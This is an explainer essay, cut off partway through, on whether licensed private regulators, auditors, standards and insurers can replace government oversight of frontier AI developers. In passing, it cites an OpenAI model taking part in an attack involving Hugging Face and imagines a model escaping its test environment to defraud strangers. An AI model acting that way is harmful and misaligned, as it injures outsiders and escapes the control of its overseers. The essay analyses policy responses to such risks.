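# Can private regulatory bodies substitute for government oversight of frontier AI?

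## What are private governance and state capacity?

Private governance of AI means that bodies outside government set, check or enforce the rules for AI developers. These bodies can include standards organizations, auditors, certifiers, insurers and the developers' contract partners. Under public oversight, a government agency does this work with authority from a statute. The debate over which approach to use centers on frontier developers, the few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose models.

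Dean Ball, an American policy researcher and a leading advocate of the private approach, describes governing in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* as writing rules, enforcing them, settling disputes about how they apply, and holding rule-breakers to account. He counts any part of this work done outside formal government as private governance. That definition covers both a family's house rules and the institutions that run financial markets, so it helps to distinguish the forms that matter for AI.

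### The forms of private governance

The forms below run roughly from the least government backing to the most.

The least official form of private governance is a company's own safety policy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023, with substantial changes. At first it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

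Some writers deny that companies governing themselves counts as governance. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) compares it to a soccer team officiating its own match, which Sawaf says is no longer refereeing. Ball also says that private governance should not mean governance by the industry. But company policies belong on the list, if only because legislators have built on them. GovAI traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act back to these policies.

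An industry standard is a written set of requirements that many companies can adopt. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, specifies how an organization should set up, run and keep improving an "AI management system" (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025). Such a system is the set of internal policies and procedures a company uses to handle its AI. In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2026), Mueller and Yoo favor standards developed by consensus in an open process with many kinds of participants. Governments often help develop standards without requiring anyone to use them. In the United States, private standards bodies work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with no regulatory powers.

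In an audit, an outside examiner checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, and the developer commonly pays. In a recent investigation similar to an audit, the evaluator METR examined an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free.

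Certification adds a formal statement by an outside body that a developer or system meets a standard. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001 (Anthropic, 2025). "Accredited" means that another body, which in many countries has some official recognition, has vouched for the certifier. The certificate covers the company's management system and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

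Courts can enforce contract terms. A customer can make a purchase conditional on security tests, and a developer can restrict what its customers do with a model. In the best-known AI case, a developer tried to restrict a government's use. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, while the Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use. A $200 million contract collapsed over the dispute, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the label with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

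Insurance conditions are contract terms under which the insurer covers losses only if the client takes certain precautions. Governments regulate insurers heavily, which puts more public authority behind these conditions than behind an ordinary sales contract. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the startup AIUC has raised $40 million to pair insurance for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) with a security and reliability standard for them. Such conditions influence only companies that want cover and can get it, and *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through business liability policies.

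Licensed private regulators are the form of private governance with the most government involvement. These private bodies set standards for developers and check compliance under a government license. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by such bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. No such regulator oversees a frontier developer yet, but under California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" that developers may choose to hire.

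The ranking is only approximate because public law can apply to any of these forms. Even company policies, at the bottom of the list, can be required by law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, although the developers still write the contents themselves.

### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. *State Capacity beyond Executive Power* (Goenaga, 2019) gives the definition most scholars use: the ability to enforce decisions that bind everyone.

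Much of the modern discussion goes back to the sociologist Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), which distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded if they are at hand but struggles to reach people once they are out of her sight. Modern democracies are the reverse, since their leaders cannot execute opponents on a whim but their tax offices can assess almost everyone's income at source.

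State capacity is infrastructural power in this sense. Two of Mann's observations bear on the oversight of large companies. He observes that a state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules, which makes despotic power over individuals more likely. He also thinks that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but, compared with most states in history, feeble against dominant groups.

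The political scientist Francis Fukuyama builds on the same distinction in *What Is Governance?* (2013), which defines governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. Governance in this sense is something that governments do well or badly. Ball uses the word in almost the opposite way, to mean an activity that anyone can take up.

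Neither Mann nor Fukuyama supplies a checklist, but their accounts point to five parts of capacity.

Authority is the legal power to make a rule binding. Mann, following Max Weber, treats a monopoly on binding rules as a state's essential function. If no statute gives an agency this power, it can ask a developer for its test results, but the developer can refuse.

Information means knowing what the regulated people and companies are doing. Mann points to the mass of records that a modern state can store and immediately recall. Governments start from a weak position on AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) contrasts AI with the early internet, which grew out of a US Defense Department project and publicly funded universities. Private companies built today's AI models with private money, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in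 2024. Kim argues that governments lose sight of where a technology is heading when they had no part in building it. The developers do not fully know either, since they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

Expertise is the skill to make sense of the information. Fukuyama treats officials' education and professionalism as a critical measure of capacity. His American example is the Progressive Era, around the start of the twentieth century, when university-trained engineers, agronomists and economists replaced officials appointed through political patronage.

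Scholars most often measure state capacity by how much tax a state collects, because collecting tax requires capacity and the revenue pays for more of it. Fukuyama warns that low tax revenue can reflect a political choice rather than an inability to collect more. The United States, for example, collected far more during the two world wars than it chooses to collect in peacetime.

Enforcement is the means to make people comply. Fukuyama notes that Weber's famous description of modern bureaucracy leaves it out. An agency can hire on merit and follow its procedures but still get little done.

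A state can be capable without being large. GSDRC's *The missing dimension of stateness* summarizes a distinction between a state's strength, meaning its ability to plan, execute and enforce, and its scope, meaning the range of functions it takes on. A government could regulate very little and do it well. Capacity also varies within a single government. Fukuyama cites research that measured capacity separately for more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies, some of them "islands of excellence" that a national average would hide. A country with a first-rate central bank may therefore have almost no ability to examine an AI model.

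### What an overseer does

An overseer's capacity is the resources it has to work with. Public and private overseers both use those resources to perform six functions. One example of a risk they might address is the first danger threshold in Anthropic's policy, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon.

1. Setting goals: someone decides how much of this risk is tolerable and what a developer must do about it.
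2. Obtaining information: the overseer gets the test results, the incident records and the access to the model that it needs.
3. Verifying claims: the developer reports that its safeguards work, and someone independent of the developer checks, for example by trying to break them.
4. Stopping an activity: if the safeguards fail, the overseer blocks the model's release or forces its withdrawal.
5. Punishing breaches: a developer that broke the rules or lied about its tests pays a fine or damages, or loses a certificate or license.
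6. Answering to the public: the overseer explains its decisions to the people who bear the risk, and they have some way, usually through elections, legislatures or courts, to change the rules or replace the overseer.

Some of these are easy to confuse. Providing information does not guarantee verification, since a developer can hand over thousands of pages of test results that nobody checks. Sawaf's point about refereeing applies to the checking, which, like licensing or adjudication, requires the judge and the judged to be different parties. Setting goals is also a separate task, because an auditor can apply a threshold competently without the standing to choose it. Anthropic concedes in its policy that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Stopping differs from punishing because an order to halt a release can prevent harm, while a fine comes after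 the breach and often after the harm.

### Substitute and complement

A private arrangement substitutes for government oversight if it performs all six functions without the state, and complements it if it performs some of them with the state. When a private auditor verifies a developer's claims and a public agency decides whether the model may go on sale, the auditor complements the agency. Ball's licensed regulators would also be complements, no matter how much of the daily work they did, because government would authorize and supervise them and a statute would supply the legal protection that attracts developers. Ball expressly leaves room for formal law and public oversight.

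A third possibility, which matters in practice, is that a private scheme performs three or four of the functions and no one performs the others. Such a scheme is not a substitute, even if a legislature treats it as one and does not regulate the field itself.

One position in the debate is that private arrangements depend on a capable state and cannot replace binding oversight. Binding oversight is oversight that a developer cannot decline and that can compel disclosure, stop an activity or impose penalties. The policy researcher Anton Leicht defends a version of this position in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. The opposing position is that private bodies are faster, better informed and safer from political abuse than a government agency, and should therefore do much of the governing. Ball and Mueller and Yoo argue for versions of it, as does The Regulatory Review's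 *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025).

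## How would licensed private regulators work, and what is the case for them?

Two detailed designs for licensed private regulators exist, and the biggest difference between them is whether a developer can refuse to take part.

### Buying regulation from a licensed company

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed a "regulatory market" for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (2023), their fuller version of the argument, starts from two problems with existing approaches. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough. If they hand the job to industry standards bodies, engineers make choices that voters should make, such as how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. A regulatory market is meant to fix both problems by having government set the goals and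 competing private regulators choose the methods.

The government first sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. The government then licenses private regulators, for-profit or nonprofit, that can show their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the field must buy regulatory services from one of them, but it can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator's power comes partly from its contract with the company and partly from government authorization to collect fines and impose requirements. The government keeps measuring results and can suspend or revoke the license of a regulator that falls short.

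Private regulators in this system are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because each must achieve the same outcome to keep its license. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investment in what they call regulatory technology. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might take data directly from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot behavior that makes accidents more likely.

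Their example for frontier AI concerns biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out what harm it can be made to do. An expert group at the licensing agency judges license applicants by a single principle: their testing must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks will not get a model to help non-state groups produce listed toxins. The experts decide what counts as "high confidence" and add more specific requirements or numbers over time.

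A private regulator could also hold licenses in many countries, with each government deciding which methods it trusts. Developers would then choose a regulator partly based on which countries it gave them access to. The United States and China would not have to agree on technical standards.

### Opting in for legal protection

Ball names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of his biggest inspirations, but his April 2025 framework rewards developers for participating instead of requiring them to.

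A legislature first creates a licensing commission. In the federal version, its members include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with appointees of Congress and the president. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry. It can also investigate these bodies and revoke their licenses, but Ball would not give it broad power to make rules.

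Each private body then publishes safety and security standards, and developers may apply to it for certification. It audits every developer it certifies once a year. Ball would certify whole companies because he thinks individual models are a poor target for regulation. Developers update their models almost weekly, and he notes that many legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models arrived would not have covered them.

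A certified developer receives a safe harbor from tort liability, the duty to pay damages to people one has wrongfully harmed, but only for harm that results from other people's misuse of a model. Victims could still sue if a model escaped from the developer's own test environment and began defrauding strangers. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would also still apply. A developer loses the safe harbor if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private regulator can withdraw it if the developer breaks the standards. Ball also offers weaker versions. Legislatures could limit the protection to incidents with less than, say, $500 million in property damage, or replace it with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could disprove with evidence.

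Ball would give up these lawsuits because he expects AI to be a platform for almost everything else, like electricity or the telephone network. People who lose money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would otherwise set the first real safety standards, based on whatever cases happened to reach them. Unlike a phone company, however, an AI developer can train its product to refuse dangerous requests, which weakens the comparison. Ball himself lists resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, but he would enforce that responsibility through certification instead of lawsuits.

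Finally, the commission regularly audits and relicenses the private regulators. If it finds that a regulator has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations, it can revoke the regulator's license, and every company the regulator certified loses its safe harbor. Ball designed this rule to prevent a race to the bottom, in which developers choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lax regulator, and B's model causes a major harm. Revoking the regulator's license would expose A to lawsuits too, so A has a reason to avoid lax regulators. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, and it deters only developers who believe the commission would use it.

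### Compulsory or voluntary

Hadfield and Clark's proposal would require developers to have a private regulator but let them choose which one. It therefore comes close to binding oversight, provided that government gives the private regulators enough power. Ball's proposal would let developers opt out and remain under ordinary tort law. He considers this an advantage because the scheme has to compete with the courts, and developers can judge which they prefer. But their incentive to join depends on how much they fear lawsuits over misuse. A developer that expects to win such cases, or to settle them cheaply, has little reason to submit to a yearly audit.

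The designs also differ in who sets the goals. In a regulatory market, government decides on the outcome before anyone gets a license. Ball's commission would mainly judge whether an applicant is technically able to do the certifications it proposes, and the private body would write the standards. Legislators could add numerical targets once they had data on real harms. Until then, a private body would largely decide how much risk of a biological attack is tolerable, the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark want government to make.

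A third version combines elements of the other two. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his framework, wants government to set the safety goals and authorize "independent verification organizations", which is also the term in California's SB 813. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, certification is voluntary, and each state may choose whether to offer protection from lawsuits. States could recognize one another's certifications, much as they do with driver's licenses.

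### Speed, skill and money

All of these designs assume that private bodies can do the daily work of oversight better than a government agency.

The most common argument for licensed private regulators is that they can act faster than government agencies. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, and so available to many more people, including criminals. If so, an agency that takes longer than a year to write a rule will often finish after the danger has spread. A private body can revise its standards without the formal public consultation that American agencies must usually hold. Fathom adds that the verification organizations would have to keep updating their methods as the technology develops.

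China complicates this argument. Hadfield and Clark describe how its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and a state-authorized standards body soon turned them into specific tests. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Nobody yet knows how these tests affect the quality or cost of the models, and Hadfield and Clark note that a one-party state can intervene in companies in ways a democracy cannot. Still, the slowness that Fathom criticizes may have more to do with democratic procedure than with government itself.

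On hiring, Mueller and Yoo report that private salaries for people with new doctorates in AI can reach $800,000, which few public pay scales can match. They add that expertise in one use of AI often does not carry over to another, so an agency would need more than a few generalists. Ball thinks fixed pay scales and slow recruitment may make hiring harder for government, but he observes that the British and American AI safety institutes "staffed themselves ably", and he does not list hiring among the problems unique to government. Hadfield and Clark argue that even if a government recruited top engineers, it could not give them the incentives and the tolerance for financial risk that inventing new tools requires. A market for regulation, they say, would let safety researchers leave AI companies and start businesses.

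Ball gives more weight to technology. He expects overseers to need advanced AI themselves, for example to write tests automatically or run agents that monitor compliance. Agencies tend to adopt new technology late, for cultural, bureaucratic and legal reasons. He accepts that they may catch up with the last decade's innovations, but doubts they will become leading users of the newest tools.

Ball also doubts that legislatures will pay for the work. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls on advanced AI chips. The controls often had bipartisan support, yet Congress underfunded the bureau, and its staff worked with outdated computer systems. When Ball wrote, its budget looked more likely to fall than to rise. He concludes that Congress might underfund even a well-designed AI agency with bipartisan support, whereas philanthropists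 have shown ample interest in funding AI governance.

This is strong evidence against relying on Congress, but a licensing commission would depend on Congress too, as Hadfield and Clark accept. Under their proposal, companies' fees would cover much of the cost of oversight, and the government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies. The government would still need secure funding and technical experts of its own to judge whether those regulators were effective.

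### The danger of a single regulator

Ball's political argument draws on public choice economics, which studies the incentives of the officials, lobbyists and politicians involved in regulation. A familiar worry is that an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, often without any corruption, because it depends on them for information. Ball is at least as worried about well-organized groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. If a single agency had power over all advanced AI, these groups could focus their lobbying on it. They might push, for instance, for a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Ball thinks they have every right to be heard, but that elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

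He then asks why regulation should be a monopoly. Americans generally distrust monopolies, yet they assume that only government can regulate. If there were several private regulators, a developer facing pointless paperwork could switch to a different one, which would discourage regulators from piling up requirements. Some regulators could also specialize, perhaps in models that anyone can download or in startups that build agents on other companies' models.

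The right to leave a regulator also helps careless developers. A company can leave to avoid pointless paperwork or to avoid rigorous scrutiny, and a regulator that needs the fees may not care about the reason. Interest groups can also lobby the commission, since it is a single public body. Ball proposes keeping its powers narrow so that they would gain less by capturing it.

His last argument against a public regulator concerns trust. Developers would benefit from sharing what they learn about attacks on their models and the best defenses, but competitors who exchange such information directly risk an antitrust investigation, so they need an intermediary. Ball accepts that government could play this part, but he expects companies to hold back if they think an agency might use the information against them or another agency might obtain it. The Frontier Model Forum, an alliance of leading developers,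 announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement supports Ball's claim about intermediaries more than his claim about regulators, because companies can be candid with an intermediary that has no power to punish them. A private regulator could cancel a developer's legal protection, so developers would have some of the same reasons to be careful with it as with a government agency.

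### Choice in place of state laws

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, defends private governance in The Regulatory Review as an alternative to AI laws made by individual American states. A developer usually offers one product nationwide, so one state's law can end up governing people in every state. Residents of other states cannot vote out the officials responsible or escape the law by moving, whereas a customer who dislikes a company's rules can buy from someone else.

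Frazier also thinks companies are better than states at finding out which rules work. Even a small startup may have more users than Wyoming has residents, and a company can measure the effect of a new policy and change it quickly. State legislatures often leave failed laws in place. He acknowledges that this requires a healthy market, and that companies may hide their results, especially when a safeguard helps the public but hurts the business. His remedy is the regulatory sandbox, in which the government reduces a company's penalties for certain harms in exchange for more information about its product.

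Frazier's argument fits consumer products better than it fits catastrophic risk. Customers can punish a chatbot company for a bad privacy policy. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model may never have been its customers, and the attacker may have chosen that model because its safeguards were weak. Only a few companies build frontier models, so customers also have fewer alternatives than the argument requires.

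Mueller and Yoo make a more modest claim for voluntary standards. An ideal system would be expert, fast, cheap to enforce and accountable to the public, but these aims conflict because public accountability takes time. They therefore compare real institutions against this ideal and call private standards the best "second-best" option. Governments have a poor record of choosing technical standards. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that let law enforcement read protected messages. A researcher found serious flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government gave up within a few years. Private standards bodies make mistakes too, but their participants can leave. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, grew tired of slow debates at one internet standards body and helped found another, which standardized much of the web.

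Companies had a commercial reason to follow web standards, because a browser that ignored them could not display other people's pages properly. Safety standards lack this advantage, and Mueller and Yoo admit that some AI standards will cost companies money without any immediate benefit. To secure compliance, they rely instead on the fear of public criticism, the threat that government will regulate if private efforts fail, and the risk of losing a lawsuit. The last two pressures come from the state. Ball's safe harbor would remove the risk of lawsuits, so a developer protected by it would have less reason to follow any standard beyond those its certification required.

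Mueller and Yoo also raise a difficulty for Hadfield and Clark. Government can set a limit for air pollution because it can measure pollution, but many of the risks of AI have no simple measure. The biological weapons example uses expert judgment instead of a number, but government then needs to find the experts, which is one of the tasks private regulation was supposed to make easier.

### What would keep a private regulator strict?

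In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage liked much of the plan and thought it might have a chance in the current political climate. He and Ball published their exchange of comments on the details without reaching a conclusion. The main difficulty with the design is that developers pay the private regulators that are supposed to restrain them.

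The threat of revocation alone may be a weak deterrent, because a private regulator's owner may care more about today's fees than about the future income it would lose with its license. A legislature could require each private regulator to deposit a large sum in advance, which it would forfeit if it were negligent and which could help compensate victims. It could also require every licensed regulator to publish its test methods and results, so that outsiders could spot weak testing before an accident. Ball's framework does not rule out either measure, but he wants few rules about how private regulators work because he expects them to discover better methods by experiment. The optional damage limit on his safe harbor would also help, because a developer that remained liable for the worst harms would have a reason to choose a strict regulator, and so would its insurer.

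Staff independence is a separate problem, because many of the people qualified to inspect frontier developers have worked for them and may own their shares. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell those shares, keeping people who recently left the industry off regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. But a strict cap would shrink the pool of experts, and better access to expertise is one of the main reasons for using private bodies. Google's proposed oversight body, FARO, has the same tension between expertise and independence. It would pay competitive salaries to attract specialists, but the companies it regulated would help fund it and be part of its governing structure. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, FARO's independence could not be assumed and would need protection.

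There may also be too few developers to support a market for private regulators. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition among regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and a real chance of losing them. Licensing regulators in many countries would not help much if their clients were the same few developers everywhere. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht also fears that the capacity for oversight could atrophy.

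### Paying for vigilance

Whether private regulators stay strict depends largely on what they are paid for. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this with a mathematical model of a compulsory regulatory market, in which AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster, in which case it would lose the prize. Under some combinations of speed and risk, which Bova and colleagues call the "dilemma zone", companies skip safety work even though society would be better off if they did it.

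Private regulators move first. A high-quality regulator spends more on tools and staff and, in the main calculations, catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. A low-quality regulator never catches one. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how to behave, so they can choose to be careful only under a high-quality one. The government cannot tell the two kinds apart in advance, but it can sometimes discover afterwards that a regulator missed something.

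Suppose first that government pays regulators a bounty for every unsafe company they catch. The public pays only for results, but a good regulator loses out because companies behave well under it. It catches nobody and earns no bounty, while still bearing the higher costs of good oversight. Regulators learn to stop investing in oversight, and companies in the dilemma zone go on cutting corners almost as if there were no regulatory market.

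The alternative is what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. Government pays every regulator, and takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behavior. Good regulators now keep their payment because the companies they oversee are safe, and bad ones tend to lose it. High quality pays when

g > (r_L − r_H) / (1 − p_L²)

where g is the payment for each company overseen, r_L and r_H are the profits of low- and high-quality regulators before the payment, and p_L is the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company. The main calculations set r_L at 0, r_H at −1 and p_L at 0, so any payment above 1 is enough. Bova and colleagues then let 50 regulators and 50 companies gradually copy their more successful peers, with a payment of 1.2. Many regulators in the dilemma zone became high-quality, though not all, because some grew complacent once the companies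 were behaving well.

Someone has to fund this payment on top of the fees companies pay. Bova and colleagues expect that companies, if left to themselves, would pay more to regulators that judge them favorably.

Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government agency that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. The agency did better in the dilemma zone, where it eliminated unsafe behavior entirely. It did worse outside the zone, because it kept slowing companies down when society would have preferred them to take the risk. Private regulators mostly stopped investing there because it was no longer profitable. They conclude that a regulatory market works better than an agency when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

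That conclusion is weaker for frontier AI than for ordinary products. The market's main advantage over the agency was avoiding excessive regulation, which stopped being an important concern when the analysis included large harms to outsiders. That advantage should therefore shrink for the catastrophic risks that worry people most. The analysis also assumes that private regulators and the agency are equally skilled, which may understate the case for private regulation, since its advocates expect private bodies to be better at detection.

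The model leaves out regulatory capture. Bova and colleagues think powerful companies would find it harder to collude with many private regulators than with one public agency, but they did not test this. The model also does not cover Ball's framework, because companies in the model cannot opt out. The government can take back a payment only if it finds out what the private regulator missed, so it needs to understand the newest AI systems and monitor the developers itself.

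## What does private oversight need from the state?

In July 2025, Anton Leicht published the fullest version of the argument that private oversight depends on a capable state, in The Dispatch. He was responding to an early version of California's SB 813, which would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a licensed private body. Leicht thinks legislators have good reason to try such schemes, but only alongside a serious effort to expand what government itself can do. His argument, with points that other writers have added, rests on four premises:

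1. Developers accept private oversight because courts could otherwise make them pay for harm.
2. A competent public body has to license private regulators and remove the bad ones.
3. Only the state can compel disclosure, stop a release or use classified intelligence.
4. Only the state answers to voters.

These premises depend on different institutions, from ordinary courts to an agency that can halt a product launch. A government may have only some of these institutions, so only some of the premises may hold there.

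### The threat of a lawsuit

Ball's safe harbor attracts developers only if it is worth more to them than the yearly audits cost. Its value depends heavily on how likely courts are to award damages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that certification costs a developer $15 million a year. Without it, the developer faces a 10 percent chance each year of paying $400 million in damages because someone misused its model. The expected loss is 0.10 × $400 million, or $40 million, so certification saves more than it costs. If the chance is only 2 percent, the expected loss falls to $8 million and certification is no longer worth the price. It breaks even at 3.75 percent. A cautious developer might pay somewhat more than its expected loss to avoid uncertainty, as people do when they buy insurance.

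Nobody knows how likely a frontier developer is to be held liable in court. Ball notes that almost all tort cases are dismissed or settled, so few produce rulings that could guide later courts, and that judges and juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. Ball criticizes the courts for this unpredictability, but Leicht points out that private governance relies on it. A developer that took reasonable care and could trust the courts to recognize this would gain much less from joining a private regulatory body.

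Clearer liability law would therefore weaken the scheme, because careful developers would have less reason to join. Careless developers might still want protection, but a strict private regulator ought to turn them away. Certification could still help careful developers prove their care in court, but that is worth less than immunity. In his earlier note on Ball's framework, Leicht objects that the scheme gives lawmakers a reason to leave bad liability law in place, which would burden every new technology that lacks private regulators.

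Victims also need to know whom to sue. A company has to register in a state where it does business and give an address where it can be served with legal papers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) observes that AI agents face no such requirement. If an agent spends days signing contracts and hiring people without supervision, anyone it harms may be unable to find out who deployed it. Private companies could run registries of agents, but each registry would cover only its own members. Hadfield therefore thinks a public registry is needed to hold agents' owners responsible to everyone else.

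The first premise holds for Ball's framework, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because depending on courts is different from depending on an expert regulator. Courts already exist, the parties pay for the expert witnesses, and a country could make the threat of lawsuits credible without employing anyone who knows how to test a model.

### Pressure without lawsuits

Political scientists call a more general version of the first premise the "shadow of hierarchy". Hierarchy here means a government's ability to impose a decision on people who object. The shadow is the influence this ability has on negotiations even when the government does not use it. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) applies the idea to European industries that regulated themselves. It starts from the familiar problem that politicians in technically complex fields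 rely on private organizations that know more than the politicians do.

*Governance with/out Government* (Börzel, 2010) explains why the threat of legislation matters. Voluntary rules cost companies money, and an industry association can rarely punish a member that breaks them. If government might otherwise impose a stricter law, a voluntary agreement looks cheap by comparison, and companies have a reason to keep it. But a government that can easily impose rules has little need to bargain. Paradoxically, the weak governments that most need private help are the least able to get it. They also cannot take back a task that a private body does badly, because they handed it over for lack of ability to do it themselves. On this view, private governance works best under a government strong enough to threaten legislation but not so strong that it can do without cooperation.

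Recent American policy fits the pattern. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed in September on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the standards binding. In December, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Under this theory, the companies' commitment would weaken if a law became less likely.

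The threat of state regulation can also undermine self-regulation, contrary to what *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* describes as a widespread assumption that industries regulate themselves only under threat. In the European intermodal transport industry, which moves freight by a combination of ships, trains and trucks, the European Commission's plan to tighten the rules caused self-regulation to collapse. The political dispute that followed ended with looser rules than before.

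Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that other pressures can sometimes replace the threat of government action. Börzel gives several examples:

- Companies may act because they would suffer if nobody did. Multinationals in South Africa invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS, though self-interest alone led them to cover only employees and their families.
- Foreign governments can put pressure on companies based in their territory.
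- Campaigners can damage a well-known brand, provided that its customers care about the issue.
- Competitors can apply pressure too. South African mining companies watched one another because one company's misconduct could lower share prices across the industry.

AI developers face some of these pressures. Ball expects them to rely heavily on their reputations when they sell to large companies, especially in regulated industries, and thinks certification could matter more to them than an ordinary government fine. But he means a government-backed certificate, so part of its value would come from the state. Insurers can also demand precautions, but Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risks without clear liability rules, which depend on the courts.

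The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about all private oversight, because some would exist even if nobody could sue. The South African example suggests that this oversight would protect developers and their customers more than strangers. Developers have good commercial reasons to prevent the theft of their models or failures that embarrass their customers, but weaker reasons to protect strangers from an attack that a model makes easier, particularly if nobody can trace the attack to the model.

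### Developers who do not fear the courts

Leicht's essay also describes developers whom the threat of lawsuits would not restrain. Many people in Silicon Valley say they are building a technology that will transform the world. If they believe it, Leicht argues, they have little reason to worry about a lawsuit that may take years, because they expect that by the time it ends, the world will be very different and they will be much richer and more powerful.

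Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer believes being first to build a transformative model is worth $100 billion. It would accept the $40 million expected loss from the earlier example if doing so raised its chance of being first by more than 0.04 percentage points. It would accept an expected loss a hundred times larger for a gain of just over four percentage points. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so once a disaster would bankrupt the developer, the threat of court-ordered damages for an even worse one adds no deterrence.

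The evidence for this claim is what developers say about their work, and they may behave differently. Investors and corporate customers may not share a chief executive's beliefs and may insist on caution. In his note on Ball's framework, Leicht concedes that cases where a developer expects money to stop mattering make up a small share of plausible outcomes, but he thinks many of the ways AI could go badly wrong are concentrated among them. He also accepts that many kinds of regulation have the same weakness, because a regulator's fine would deter such a developer no more than a court's award. He thinks government has an advantage because it can escalate to preventive measures before a model is released. If he is right, an agency that could only impose fines would do little better than the courts.

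### Removing a bad regulator

Supporters of private regulators largely accept the second premise. Ball calls the licensing body the source of all the authority private regulators would have. Hadfield writes that the integrity of a regulatory market "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate the private regulators. The disagreement is over how capable the licensing body has to be.

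Another example with invented numbers shows what depends on it. Five companies share a private regulator, and each values its safe harbor at $500 million. Under a lax regulator, each company has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster. Under a strict one, the chance is 0.5 percent. If p is this chance and the companies' disasters are independent, the chance that at least one of the five has a disaster in a given year is

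1 − (1 − p)⁵

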